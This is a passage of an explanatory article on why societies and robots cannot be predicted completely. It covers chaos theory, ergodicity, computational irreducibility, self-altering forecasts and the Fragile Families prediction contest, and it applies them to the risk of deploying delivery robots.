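# Why society and robots cannot be predicted completely, and how to manage the risk of deploying robots

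## What does it mean to say that a society or a robot cannot be predicted?

The predictability of robots in society is the extent to which anyone can say in advance what a machine will do among people. It has become a practical safety question because delivery robots, driverless cars and cleaning machines now share streets and buildings with people who never agreed to work alongside them. Work on this question draws on robotics, safety engineering and the study of complex systems. These systems, such as cities, have many interacting parts that adapt to one another, and they exchange energy or information with their surroundings.

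### The argument in steps

One pessimistic answer joins a claim about societies to a claim about machines. An article from the World Economic Forum (2017) put the two together shortly after the heads of more than 100 AI companies had written to the UN about autonomous weapons. The article located the larger threat in the machines themselves, on the ground that behaviour in complex systems can be much less predictable than the sum of individual actions. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

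1. No computer model can say exactly what will happen in a society.
2. What a robot does among people depends partly on what those people do.
3. So nobody can predict completely what a robot will do among people (from 1 and 2).
4. Some of the behaviour that nobody can predict will be harmful.
5. Nobody can prevent, in advance, harmful behaviour that nobody can predict.
6. So nobody can prevent, in advance, all harmful behaviour by robots among people (from 3, 4 and 5).

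Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend premise 1 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that nobody can obtain the models, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system, but they do not claim that its dynamics would be uncomputable if somebody had them. Premise 2 is hard to deny for any robot with sensors, since a robot that took no account of people would be dangerous. Premise 4 is a claim about likelihood, because much unpredictable behaviour is harmless, such as which side of a lamp post a robot passes.

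Premise 5 probably deserves the most suspicion, although it looks like a truism. A stair gate prevents a toddler's fall even though no parent can predict when the toddler will head for the stairs. The word "completely" in step 3 is also imprecise. Nobody can predict even a toaster completely, so what matters is how much we can't predict and whether that includes anything dangerous.

Steps 1 to 6 do not support the further conclusion, which some people draw, that robots should stay off the streets. That conclusion would need a premise about how much harm is acceptable and what to compare that harm with.

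### One robot on a pavement

One example of a robot is a six-wheeled box that delivers groceries along the pavement. It weighs 35 kilograms when loaded and travels at no more than 6 kilometres an hour. Cameras and distance sensors send data to a computer, which sets the speed and steering many times a second.

A system is *deterministic* if its present state fixes every later state, whether or not anyone can calculate them. The robot's computer can be nearly deterministic. If an engineer plays it the same sensor recording twice, starting from the same internal state, it should issue the same steering commands both times.

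A system is *predictable* if someone can forecast it to a stated accuracy, over a stated time, from information available beforehand. An engineer who knows a robot's speed and planned path can usually predict where it will be in two seconds to within half a metre, but nobody can predict where it will be at ten past three tomorrow that accurately from tonight's orders alone. It does not help that the robot's computer is deterministic, because tomorrow's steering commands depend on camera images that do not exist yet. A claim that a robot is unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the accuracy, the time and the information available.

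The pavement is an *open environment*, a setting whose possible objects, people and events nobody can list completely in advance. In a fenced warehouse aisle, a robot will meet only shelves, pallets, other robots and an occasional technician. On a pavement, it may encounter a dog on a long lead, an abandoned mattress, somebody in an inflatable costume, or something nobody thought to list.

*Adverse behaviour* is conduct by a robot that causes harm or creates a hazard, whether or not any part has failed. Suppose the robot stops at a dropped kerb, as its designers intended, because a person is standing in front of it. Every component has worked, but the behaviour is adverse because a wheelchair user who is halfway across the road now cannot get onto the pavement.

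### Events, rates and bounds

The question "What will the robot do?" can be about a single event, such as whether a particular robot will hit somebody outside the bakery on Tuesday. It can also be about a rate, such as how many people a fleet of a thousand such robots will hit in a year, or about a bound, such as how bad a hit can be.

Some of these questions are easier to answer than others. Nobody can answer the bakery question a week ahead. After enough kilometres, the fleet operator may be able to predict the yearly number rather well, as long as the streets and the software stay much as they were. How hard the robot can hit somebody can be calculated from its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. For a 35-kilogram robot, that is about 49 joules at 6 kilometres an hour and about 540 joules at 20. A speed limiter on the motor therefore caps the energy the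 robot brings to any collision, whoever steps out and whenever they do it.

That is a counterexample to premise 5 as it stands, because the speed limiter prevents high-energy collisions that nobody foresaw. But the premise is still partly right. Low collision energy does not guarantee safety, since a frail person may fall after a light knock or step back into traffic. A bound also covers only the kind of harm that somebody thought to bound, so the speed limiter does nothing for the wheelchair user at the kerb. And every bound holds only under certain conditions. Ten seconds from now the robot can be at most 17 metres from where it is, unless somebody puts it in a van, which might happen on a public street.

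Ronald and Sipper (2001) made a related distinction between industrial and autonomous robots. Classical engineering requires that automation produce no surprises, while autonomous robots produce a mild form of surprise, which the paper calls "unsurprising surprise". The delivery robot's detour around a mattress fits the phrase. Nobody foresaw it, but that doesn't matter as long as the robot moves slowly and stays on the pavement.

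### A deterministic rule that nobody can forecast for long

Unpredictability does not require chance, free will, or a large number of people.

The French mathematician Laplace gave the classic statement of determinism two centuries ago. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English edition 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain", but the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. He therefore distinguished what the present determines from what people can predict. Later readers have often treated the two as the same, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) traces much of the confusion about chaos to that mistake.

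A one-line rule is enough to show the difference:

x(n+1) = 4x(n)(1 − x(n))

Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply by four, and repeat with the result. From 0.3 the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943. Mathematicians call this rule a logistic map, and biologists have used maps of this family as toy models of a population, with x as its share of the largest possible size. There is no chance anywhere in it, and the starting number fixes the whole sequence. Now run it from two starting numbers that differ by one part in a million:

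| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 0.583 | 0.511 | 0.071 |
| 17 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.027 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 | 0.104 |
| 19 | 0.379 | 0.008 | 0.371 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The two sequences look the same for the first ten steps, but by step 20 one population is near its maximum and the other is close to extinction.

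The gap roughly doubles at each step. This is an average: errors grow fast when x is close to 0 or 1 and shrink when it is close to 0.5, which is why the gap narrows between steps 16 and 17. Write δ for the error in the starting number and λ for the average growth rate of small errors, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. After n steps the error is then about δe^(λn). A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ has to stop when δe^(λn) reaches Δ, and solving for n gives the *prediction horizon*, meaning how far ahead a forecast stays within a chosen error:

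n ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

For this map λ is ln 2, about 0.693, which means that errors double. With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the horizon is ln(100,000)/0.693, or about 17 steps. In the table the gap first passes 0.1 at step 18.

The horizon grows only with the logarithm of the starting precision. An instrument a million times better, which lowers δ to 10⁻¹², extends the horizon only from about 17 steps to about 37. Each extra decimal place adds a little over three steps, so a horizon of 100 steps would need a starting number correct to about 31 decimal places. An ordinary computer keeps about 16 significant digits, so even with the exact rule and the exact start, its own rounding limits the horizon to roughly 50 steps. *Predictability*, a long review of the mathematics by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, concludes that in general the growth rate λ basically determines the horizon, while the starting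 error and the tolerance hardly matter.

They also warn against relying too heavily on the formula. Strictly, λ describes the growth of infinitely small errors over an infinitely long time, whereas real forecasts have finite errors and cover finite periods. More importantly for the argument about societies, sensitivity to the starting state is only one of the obstacles they describe. A system with very many parts needs more data than anyone can handle, and people rarely know the laws of a real system exactly. The logistic map avoids both problems because it has one variable and a perfectly known law, which is not true of any city. The map proves that long forecasts can fail even for a deterministic system. It does not prove that societies are chaotic or show how far ahead they can be predicted, so premise 1 needs separate evidence.

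The modern study of chaos goes back to a weather problem that the MIT meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied in the early 1960s, using three equations for a fluid heated from below. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963) showed that in systems that never settle into repetition, two imperceptibly different states can evolve into considerably different ones. Since every real measurement contains some error, he concluded that an acceptable forecast of the exact state in the distant future may well be impossible.

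In the same paper, Lorenz also remarked that the statistics of turbulent flow often behave regularly even though its details do not, and his equations had bounded solutions. The logistic map has regular statistics and bounded values too. If we know the starting number to only six places, we can't predict individual values after about 17 steps, so we can't say whether step 1,000 will be above 0.9. But from almost any start, about 20.5 per cent of all steps in a long run will be above 0.9, and no step will ever be above 1.

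This is also why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "myth" that chaotic systems are unpredictable. Weather is chaotic, but forecasters can still make useful predictions a few days ahead. They run their model many times from slightly different starting states, and if it rains in 30 per cent of the runs, they announce a 30 per cent chance of rain.

### Random systems with steady averages

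Conversely, even a highly random system can have averages that people can forecast closely. Knowing that a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a six barely helps anyone predict the next throw. Over 6,000 throws, however, the number of sixes will be within 57 of 1,000 about 95% of the time. The relative spread is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of throws, so a hundred times as many throws makes the forecast ten times as precise.

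Insurers rely on being able to predict roughly how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. If a company insures 100,000 households, each with a one in a hundred chance of a claim in a given year, it will pay between 938 and 1,062 claims in about nineteen years out of twenty.

The calculation assumes that a fire in one house doesn't affect the chance of a fire in another. If the houses are instead insured against floods and all stand on one flood plain, the yearly average may be the same, but most years will bring few claims and a flood year will bring thousands. A robot fleet can resemble the houses on the flood plain because its machines run the same software. Engineers use the term *correlated failure* when many machines fail at once because they share software or meet the same trigger. A steady collision rate over three quiet years would then be a poor guide to the rate in a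 year when the fleet receives a faulty update.

A system that seems unpredictable at one level of description may be regular at another. In *Mastering Uncertainty*, the physicist Sornette (2025) gives the example of air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but their average behavior follows the simple gas law pV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. He takes this as grounds for optimism about markets and societies too, which is a much bolder claim, because people, unlike gas molecules, can change their behavior in response to a forecast.

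### Chance and ignorance

A forecaster may be uncertain because the outcome is a matter of chance, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty, or because the forecaster lacks information that exists, which they call epistemic uncertainty. Sornette counts the roll of a fair die and the decay of a radioactive atom as chance, and attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited knowledge, incomplete models or badly framed questions.

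Laplace illustrates ignorance with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Somebody is about to draw from urn C. A person who knows only this should put the probability of a black ball at one third. If that person learns that urn A holds white balls, the probability rises to one half. If urn B turns out to hold white balls too, a black ball is certain. The probability changes because the person learns about the other urns, while the contents of urn C stay the same.

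The border between ignorance and real chance is not always clear. Laplace would have put the die on the side of ignorance, because he thought the path of a single molecule of air was as regular as a planet's orbit and that the only difference was our ignorance of it. The decaying atom is a better candidate for real chance. For somebody deploying a robot, the useful test is whether more information would help, and what it would cost. If a child is hidden behind a parked van, the operator lacks information that a second camera across the street might provide. Whether the child will run left or right three seconds from now may already be fixed in the child's brain, but no camera will show it. The operator has to treat it much like the throw of a die, by estimating how often children run out and keeping the robot slow enough to stop.

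All the uncertainty in the logistic map is ignorance of the later digits of the starting number, so in principle a better instrument always helps. But predicting each further step requires twice the precision. Showing that some uncertainty is only ignorance therefore does not show that anyone can remove it in practice.

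## Is society impossible to model, or only hard to model?

Premise 1 of the argument is that no computer model can predict exactly what will happen in a society. Four lines of reasoning support it, and each would apply no matter how much data and computing power we had.

Whether society is impossible to model depends on what counts as a model. Take a town with one bridge. An exact model would predict the second each driver crosses next Tuesday. A statistical model would predict the number of crossings, with a margin of error. A partial model would cover only a few things, such as how long a queue takes to clear after one lane closes. Somebody planning to send delivery robots over the bridge needs statistical and partial models, but not an exact one.

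### Seven properties of complex systems

The most ambitious case that complex systems are impossible to model is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe, who has a medical degree and runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They accept that complex systems obey the laws of physics, but argue that nobody can use those laws to calculate what such a system will do, because its complexity exceeds human powers of mathematical modelling. They use this premise to argue against the possibility of human-level AI, but the premise would apply to a town as much as to a brain.

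Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, picks out seven properties that complex systems have according to the book. In a town they would look roughly like this:

- Change. The system's boundaries move, and new kinds of element arrive while old ones vanish. The town gains a suburb and electric scooters, and loses its horses.
- Element-dependent interactions. What one element does to another depends on what kinds of thing they are. A police officer's raised hand stops a car, and a child's may not.
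- Force overlay. All four basic physical forces act together.
- Non-ergodicity. Nobody can predict the system's path by averaging over its possible states.
- Drivenness. A steady supply of energy, here food and fuel, keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context-dependence. The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, as it does when commuters arrive.
- Chaos. Small errors grow, as they do in the logistic map.

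Most of these properties do little on their own to make a system hard to model. Force overlay also applies to a brick, whose fall is easy to predict. Chaos limits how far ahead a model can predict, but doesn't rule out prediction altogether. The claim is that a system with all seven properties, which Simon calls "fully complex", cannot be modelled accurately enough for the task at hand. The claim therefore depends on the task, since a bus timetable requires a much less accurate model than predicting the movements of every passenger.

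Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith describe complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological use, which makes the impossibility of modelling them true almost by definition. It would then be an open question whether any actual town is a complex system in that sense. Rapaport adds that the experts they cite for this description call complex systems "algorithmic", and so seem to disagree with them.

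### Ergodicity and a gamble

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rest the formal part of the argument on ergodicity. Roughly, a system is ergodic if watching one copy of it for long enough gives the same averages as looking at all its possible copies at once. In symbols, for almost every starting state x,

(1/n) [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n → ∞

Here T moves the system forward one step, f is the quantity the observer measures, and E[f] is the average of f over all states, weighted by their probability. The formula relies on the system being ergodic, which means that its states do not fall into separate regions, each with some positive probability, that the system never leaves. The logistic map is ergodic, so almost every starting number gives the same share of steps above 0.9, 20.5 per cent.

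Without ergodicity, the average over time can differ from the average over many copies of a system. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the economics literature in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's wealth grows by 50 per cent or shrinks by 40 per cent. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth over many copies of the game grows by 5 per cent a round. But a long run of one game contains about as many bad rounds as good ones, and a good round followed by a bad one multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, so a single player's wealth typically shrinks by about 5 per cent a round.

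If many players start with £100 each and play 100 rounds, their expected wealth is about £13,150, but the median player ends with 52p. Only about 14 per cent of players finish with more than they started with, and a few who win huge sums pull up the average.

The gamble shows that a population average can be a poor guide to one person's prospects. But people can still model the gamble, because its rule never changes and a few hundred recorded rounds would show that each factor comes up about half the time. The results in the last paragraph then follow by arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems.

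Their other example is a bottle of water. They call its particles ergodic when the water is in equilibrium and non-ergodic when somebody heats or shakes it. By that description, water heating in a kettle is non-ergodic. Nobody can follow its molecules, but we can still calculate that a 2-kilowatt kettle will bring a litre from 20 degrees to boiling in about 2 minutes 47 seconds if it loses no heat.

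### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith use the concept of ergodicity in an argument about machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training data. Its error rate will stay low in use only if the situations it meets come from the same probability distribution as that data. They argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition, so good results in training and testing do not guarantee good results in the future. This problem is usually called *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it later meets.

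The step does not follow, because a non-ergodic process can have fixed probabilities that an observer can learn. For example, one coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and somebody picks one of them at random and tosses it for ever. Averaged over both possible picks, the chance of heads is 0.5, but the share of heads in the actual run will settle at 0.8 or 0.2, so the process is non-ergodic by Landgrebe and Smith's definition. The chosen coin still has the same chance of heads on every toss, and an observer soon learns what that chance is. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 16 heads and 4 tails the odds are 4¹² to one, or nearly 17 million to one.

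An ergodic process can also shift after someone has studied it. Suppose someone swaps the two coins at random moments, on average once every ten years. Over many centuries the share of heads approaches 0.5 whichever coin came first, so the process is ergodic. But an observer who studies it for a month and then relies on the result will eventually be badly wrong.

Non-ergodicity does cause trouble when somebody applies data from one run to another. A month with the 80 per cent coin is poor preparation for a game with the 20 per cent coin, and data on drivers in one town may predict drivers in the next town poorly. The remedy is to collect data in the new place.

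The argument needs the separate premise that the statistics of a society change too quickly for anyone to keep up. Landgrebe and Smith, quoted in an anonymous reader's review of their book (Astral Codex Ten, *Your Book Review*, 2023), write of a "constantly changing, evasive distribution", because new behaviour can emerge at every stage. Saba's 2022 review, which shares the book's title, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argues that no amount of training data could be enough for driverless cars, since their collective behaviour might change the rules of the traffic they were trained on. That is a better reason to expect a shift than non-ergodicity is. The speed of such changes has to be measured, though, and a model that goes out of date in a year may still be useful to an operator who refits it every month.

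### Impossible, or beyond current mathematics

Rapaport distinguishes an epistemic "cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, from a logical "cannot", meaning that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim logical impossibility and compare it with the halting problem, the task of writing a program that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write such a program. Rapaport objects that the book contains no comparable proof about complex systems, only the failure of known methods and the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg that the obstacle is permanent. Landgrebe and Smith reply that removing the obstacle would take a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus. Perhaps it would, but people have made major discoveries before, including the calculus, so this reply does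 not establish logical impossibility.

The closest Rapaport finds to a logical argument in the book is a remark that any approximation must fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim about the amount of computation required, but it looks more like the widening gap in the logistic map. If so, the deviation limits how far ahead a forecast can reach but does not prevent short forecasts.

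Simon accepts that good approximations get harder to find as a system becomes more chaotic and changeable, but doubts that they are impossible to find in principle. He cites two NASA missions as evidence: DART, which struck a small asteroid in 2022, and OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a sample of another. Both are weak evidence about societies, because people, unlike asteroids, can change their behavior in response to predictions about them.

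His distinction between a particular system and its type is more useful here. Meteorologists may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will make landfall, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. A traffic engineer can likewise simulate a typical wet Friday on the bridge without claiming to reproduce the coming one. These simulations help estimate how often an event happens, but they don't help predict a single occurrence.

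Simon and Rapaport also ask why anyone would need an exact model to act. When people manage in storms and stock markets, they do so with rough approximations. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith hold that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. If they are right, acting adequately among people does not require an exact forecast of them. The dispute is then about whether a machine can also act adequately without one, and settling it would not show how predictable society is.

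Saba finds much of the book convincing but has two reservations. The first is that "never" may be too strong, because somebody may yet discover the necessary mathematics. The second is that engineers can build things they cannot model, such as programs that rewrite themselves while they run. Saba offers the second point in support of human-level AI, but it is also a reason to worry about robots, because a company could put a machine it cannot model on a public pavement.

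In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith concede that mathematics can model complex systems "partially, approximately, and for limited purposes". This may be the paper's most important passage for the question of whether society can be modeled. One such limited purpose is estimating how many people will be on the bridge at five o'clock.

### A model as complex as the town

The philosopher Paul Cilliers gave a different argument for premise 1. He argued that nobody can compress complexity, so an adequate model must be at least as complex as the thing it describes. Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, builds on this and concludes that people and social systems are unpredictable in principle, not just because we lack data and computing power.

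The reasoning is that every model leaves something out, and in a system whose parts all affect one another, the omitted part may matter. A town has no natural boundary, so the modeller has to choose one and can never be certain that everything outside it is irrelevant. A perfect model would leave nothing out, but a full-scale copy of the town that ran at the town's own speed would not show events before they happened in the real town.

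A string of n noughts and ones can record the results of n coin tosses. There are 2ⁿ such strings, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ strings that are more than ten digits shorter. Each shorter string can describe at most one record, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a description that short. Nearly every long record of coin tosses can therefore hardly be compressed, yet its share of heads is as easy to forecast as the share of sixes in many throws of a die.

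It is less clear whether a society resists compression in this way. The logistic map produces an endless, irregular-looking sequence from one line of algebra, so complicated behaviour does not prove that the exact model must be large. Cilliers's claim is plausible for a society because millions of people each have their own history, but it is unproven. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report in *Computational foundations of the human world* that researchers have found consistent large-scale patterns, such as economic output growing faster than population as cities get bigger, but do not yet have a unified theory that derives such patterns from individual interactions.

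Birhane accepts that some statistical prediction is possible, as it is with the coin tosses. Because people have habits and societies have conventions, a forecaster may be able to predict someone's general patterns of behavior under certain conditions, within a certain context and time. But Birhane rules out precise prediction of a specific action.

Birhane also argues that what a model leaves out depends on somebody's purposes. A portrait, a shop mannequin and a pig can each stand in for a human being, depending on whether the user wants to remember a friend, buy clothes or study biology. This objection applies even to an accurate statistical model. For example, if an operator's model of the pavement counts only collisions, it may forecast them very well but will omit a wheelchair user whom a stationary robot has trapped in the road.

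### Processes without shortcuts

Even with an exact model of the town and perfect data, forecasting might be impossible in practice, for a reason Wolfram gives in *A New Kind of Science*. A process is *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out how it will behave is to go through almost as many steps of computation as the process itself.

Chaos is a different obstacle from irreducibility, because a chaotic process can still have a shortcut. For example, if the logistic map xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ) starts at sin²θ, its value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). A forecaster with enough digits of the starting number can therefore calculate step 1,000 without calculating the 999 steps before it. No forecaster can skip steps this way in an irreducible process, even with perfect knowledge of the rule and the start.

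Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a next colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so it is irreducible. Wolfram strongly suspects, but has not shown, that the human brain's overall behaviour is irreducible as well.

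Machine learning does not seem to solve the problem. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram describes training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's evolution, then asking it to continue new examples from their beginnings. The network mostly got simple behaviour right, but its output for complicated behaviour was often vaguely right and missing the details.

Approximate predictions may be enough. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, point out that the pessimistic conclusion assumes a need for infinite precision. They tried to find a coarser substitute for each of the 256 rules by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and giving each block a single value. A substitute counted only if running the original rule and then grouping the cells gave the same result as grouping the cells first and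 then running the substitute. They found substitutes for 240 of the rules.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a block is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. One step for the blocks covers three steps for the cells. We can therefore predict, without simulating the individual cells, that an isolated run of 11 black blocks will lose one block at each end per step and disappear after six steps, or 18 steps of the original rule.

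Even rule 110 has a coarse description, though it contains almost no information. The five-cell pattern white-black-white-black-white can occur in the starting row but never afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the resulting dynamics trivial, and as a forecast they are. But safety engineers look for this kind of bound, a guarantee that some pattern will never occur, and it holds here even though there is no shortcut for predicting the process cell by cell.

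They found nothing for the remaining 16 rules, and they could not tell whether the reason was limited computing power or something deeper. This is a reason to be less optimistic than Sornette, who calls Wolfram's message misleading, cites the gas law against it, and treats irreducibility as a failure to identify the relevant variables. The right variables sometimes exist, but nobody has shown that they always do, or that the number of people hurt on a particular bridge is one of them.

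Wolfram writes in his essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", meaning features that people can predict with limited effort. This narrows the disagreement to whether the features of a society that people care about lie in such pockets, which has to be settled feature by feature.

Computer science has a similar gap between exact and adequate answers. Hamilton and colleagues note that for some problems, no known method is fast in the worst case, but almost all cases that arise in practice can be solved quickly. They also warn that for other problems, even an approximate answer is very hard to compute.

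### Forecasts that change what people do

Unlike cells and gas molecules, people often change their behavior in response to forecasts about them. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". For example, if traders hear a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall, they will sell on the third day and make the forecast wrong. Popper also argued more generally that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on what people come to know, and nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow. He added that this argument still allows predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

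A forecast can also make itself true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton told the story of a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published forecast about people can be correct even if those people read it. A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction.

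Suppose the town's traffic office publishes a forecast f of the share of drivers who will use the bridge tomorrow. The higher the forecast, the more drivers go the long way round, and the share that actually uses the bridge is

0.9 − 0.6f

If the office publishes 0.80, the share is 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42, and the forecast is badly wrong. A correct forecast has to equal the share it produces, so f = 0.9 − 0.6f. This gives 1.6f = 0.9, or f = 0.5625. If the office publishes 0.5625, 56.25 per cent of drivers use the bridge.

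A correct forecast also exists with other numbers, as long as behaviour responds continuously, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in behaviour. Let R(f) be the share that results when f is forecast. Because a share always lies between 0 and 1, the difference R(f) − f is at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 1. The difference is continuous, so it must equal zero at some f from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers several quantities at once.

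If the share of drivers who take the bridge does not change continuously with the forecast, there may be no published forecast that comes true. Suppose every driver takes the bridge if the forecast is 0.5 or lower and avoids it otherwise. A forecast of 0.5 or lower then produces a share of 1, and a higher one produces a share of 0, so every published forecast is wrong. Crowds seldom behave like that, because drivers lose patience at different points, but one person easily can. A teenager who sees on a robot's display which way it expects him to step can always step the other way. The robot's forecast might still be right if it did not display it.

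There can also be more than one correct forecast. In Merton's story, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if the depositors believed it, so a forecaster who publishes either one helps determine the outcome.

Finally, the proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it assumes that the forecaster knows R. A traffic office that does not know R might publish a forecast, observe the result, and publish that result as the next day's forecast. Starting from 0.80, it would observe 0.42, then 0.648, 0.511, 0.593 and 0.544, approaching 0.5625. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the previous one, in the opposite direction. But if drivers reacted more strongly, so that the share was 1 − f, the forecasts would alternate between 0.80 and 0.20 forever, even though a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

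Machine-learning researchers now study this under the name *performative prediction*, a term Birhane takes from Juan Perdomo and colleagues. For instance, traffic predictions influence traffic, and stock price predictions influence trading. Perdomo and colleagues proved a result much like the one for the bridge, that repeated retraining converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

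A forecast can keep coming true and still be misleading, and Birhane gives predictive policing as an example. Suppose that two districts each have 100 offences a year, and that the percentage of offences police record in each district equals its percentage of the patrols. If district A happens to get 60 per cent of the patrols and district B gets the rest, police will record 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Software trained on those records will recommend sending 60 per cent of the patrols to A again, and the next year's records will match its forecast. The match makes A look more criminal than B, but the records differ only because A gets more patrols.

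### What is left of premise 1

The four arguments bear very differently on the three kinds of model:

| Argument | Exact model | Statistical model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith: complex systems | Beyond known methods, but without a proof of impossibility | Fails where statistics shift, which non-ergodicity alone does not show | They accept that these exist |
| Cilliers and Birhane: incompressibility | Would have to be as complex as the society | Possible for a stated context and time | Possible, but the modeller may leave out what matters |
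| Wolfram: irreducibility | No quicker than the society itself, if societies are irreducible | Often possible for simple automata, with no guarantee for societies | Some always exist, though perhaps not useful ones |
| Popper and Merton: self-altering forecasts | A public forecast of one person's choice may be impossible | A correct public forecast exists if the response is continuous | Has to include people's response where they see the forecast |

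We can therefore accept Premise 1 for exact models, although more because nobody could collect the data than because anybody has proved it. Step 3, that nobody can predict completely what a robot will do among people, needs only this version of the premise. The claim that nobody can forecast how often robots will hurt people is much stronger. It would need evidence that the relevant statistics change faster than anyone can measure them, which arguments from principle cannot supply.

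## How accurately have human lives and social events been predicted?

Researchers have measured how large prediction errors are, because this cannot be worked out from principles alone. The most convincing measurements come from contests in which an organiser gives every team the same data about people's pasts, keeps the later outcomes secret, and scores all the predictions in the same way. If no team does well, the poor results are hard to blame on one team's methods.

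### A contest to predict teenagers' lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known contest of this kind, the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used a survey that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables for each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The data included interviews with parents and teachers and vocabulary test results.

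The teams had to predict six outcomes when the child was 15: school grades, perseverance ("grit"), eviction, material hardship, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions.

The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecaster who predicts the average for everybody:

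R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the actual outcome, ŷ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. Suppose four pupils have grades of 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4, and the training average is 3. If we predict 3 for all of them, the squared errors add up to 2.5. If a model predicts 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, its squared errors add up to 0.75, so its R² is 1 − 0.75/2.5 = 0.7. A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

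The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² measures squared error, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11 per cent (√0.8 is about 0.89), and an R² of 0.05 by 2.5 per cent.

A much simpler model did almost as well. It beat many of the submissions using only the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the same outcome or a similar one measured at age nine. The teams also made similar mistakes. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. The teams had used many different techniques, so technique was probably not the main problem. Either the data lacked the necessary information, or the outcomes depended heavily on chance.

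### Why the predictions failed

To investigate, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people in 40 of the surveyed families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divided prediction error into two parts. Consider all the people who look identical in the data. The best prediction for each of them is the average outcome of that group. *Irreducible error* is the prediction error that remains for given input data even with the best possible model, which here means the spread of outcomes around the group's average. Learning error is the extra error a model makes by getting that average wrong. In symbols,

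E[(y − ŷ)²] = E[Var(y | x)] + E[(ŷ − E[y | x])²]

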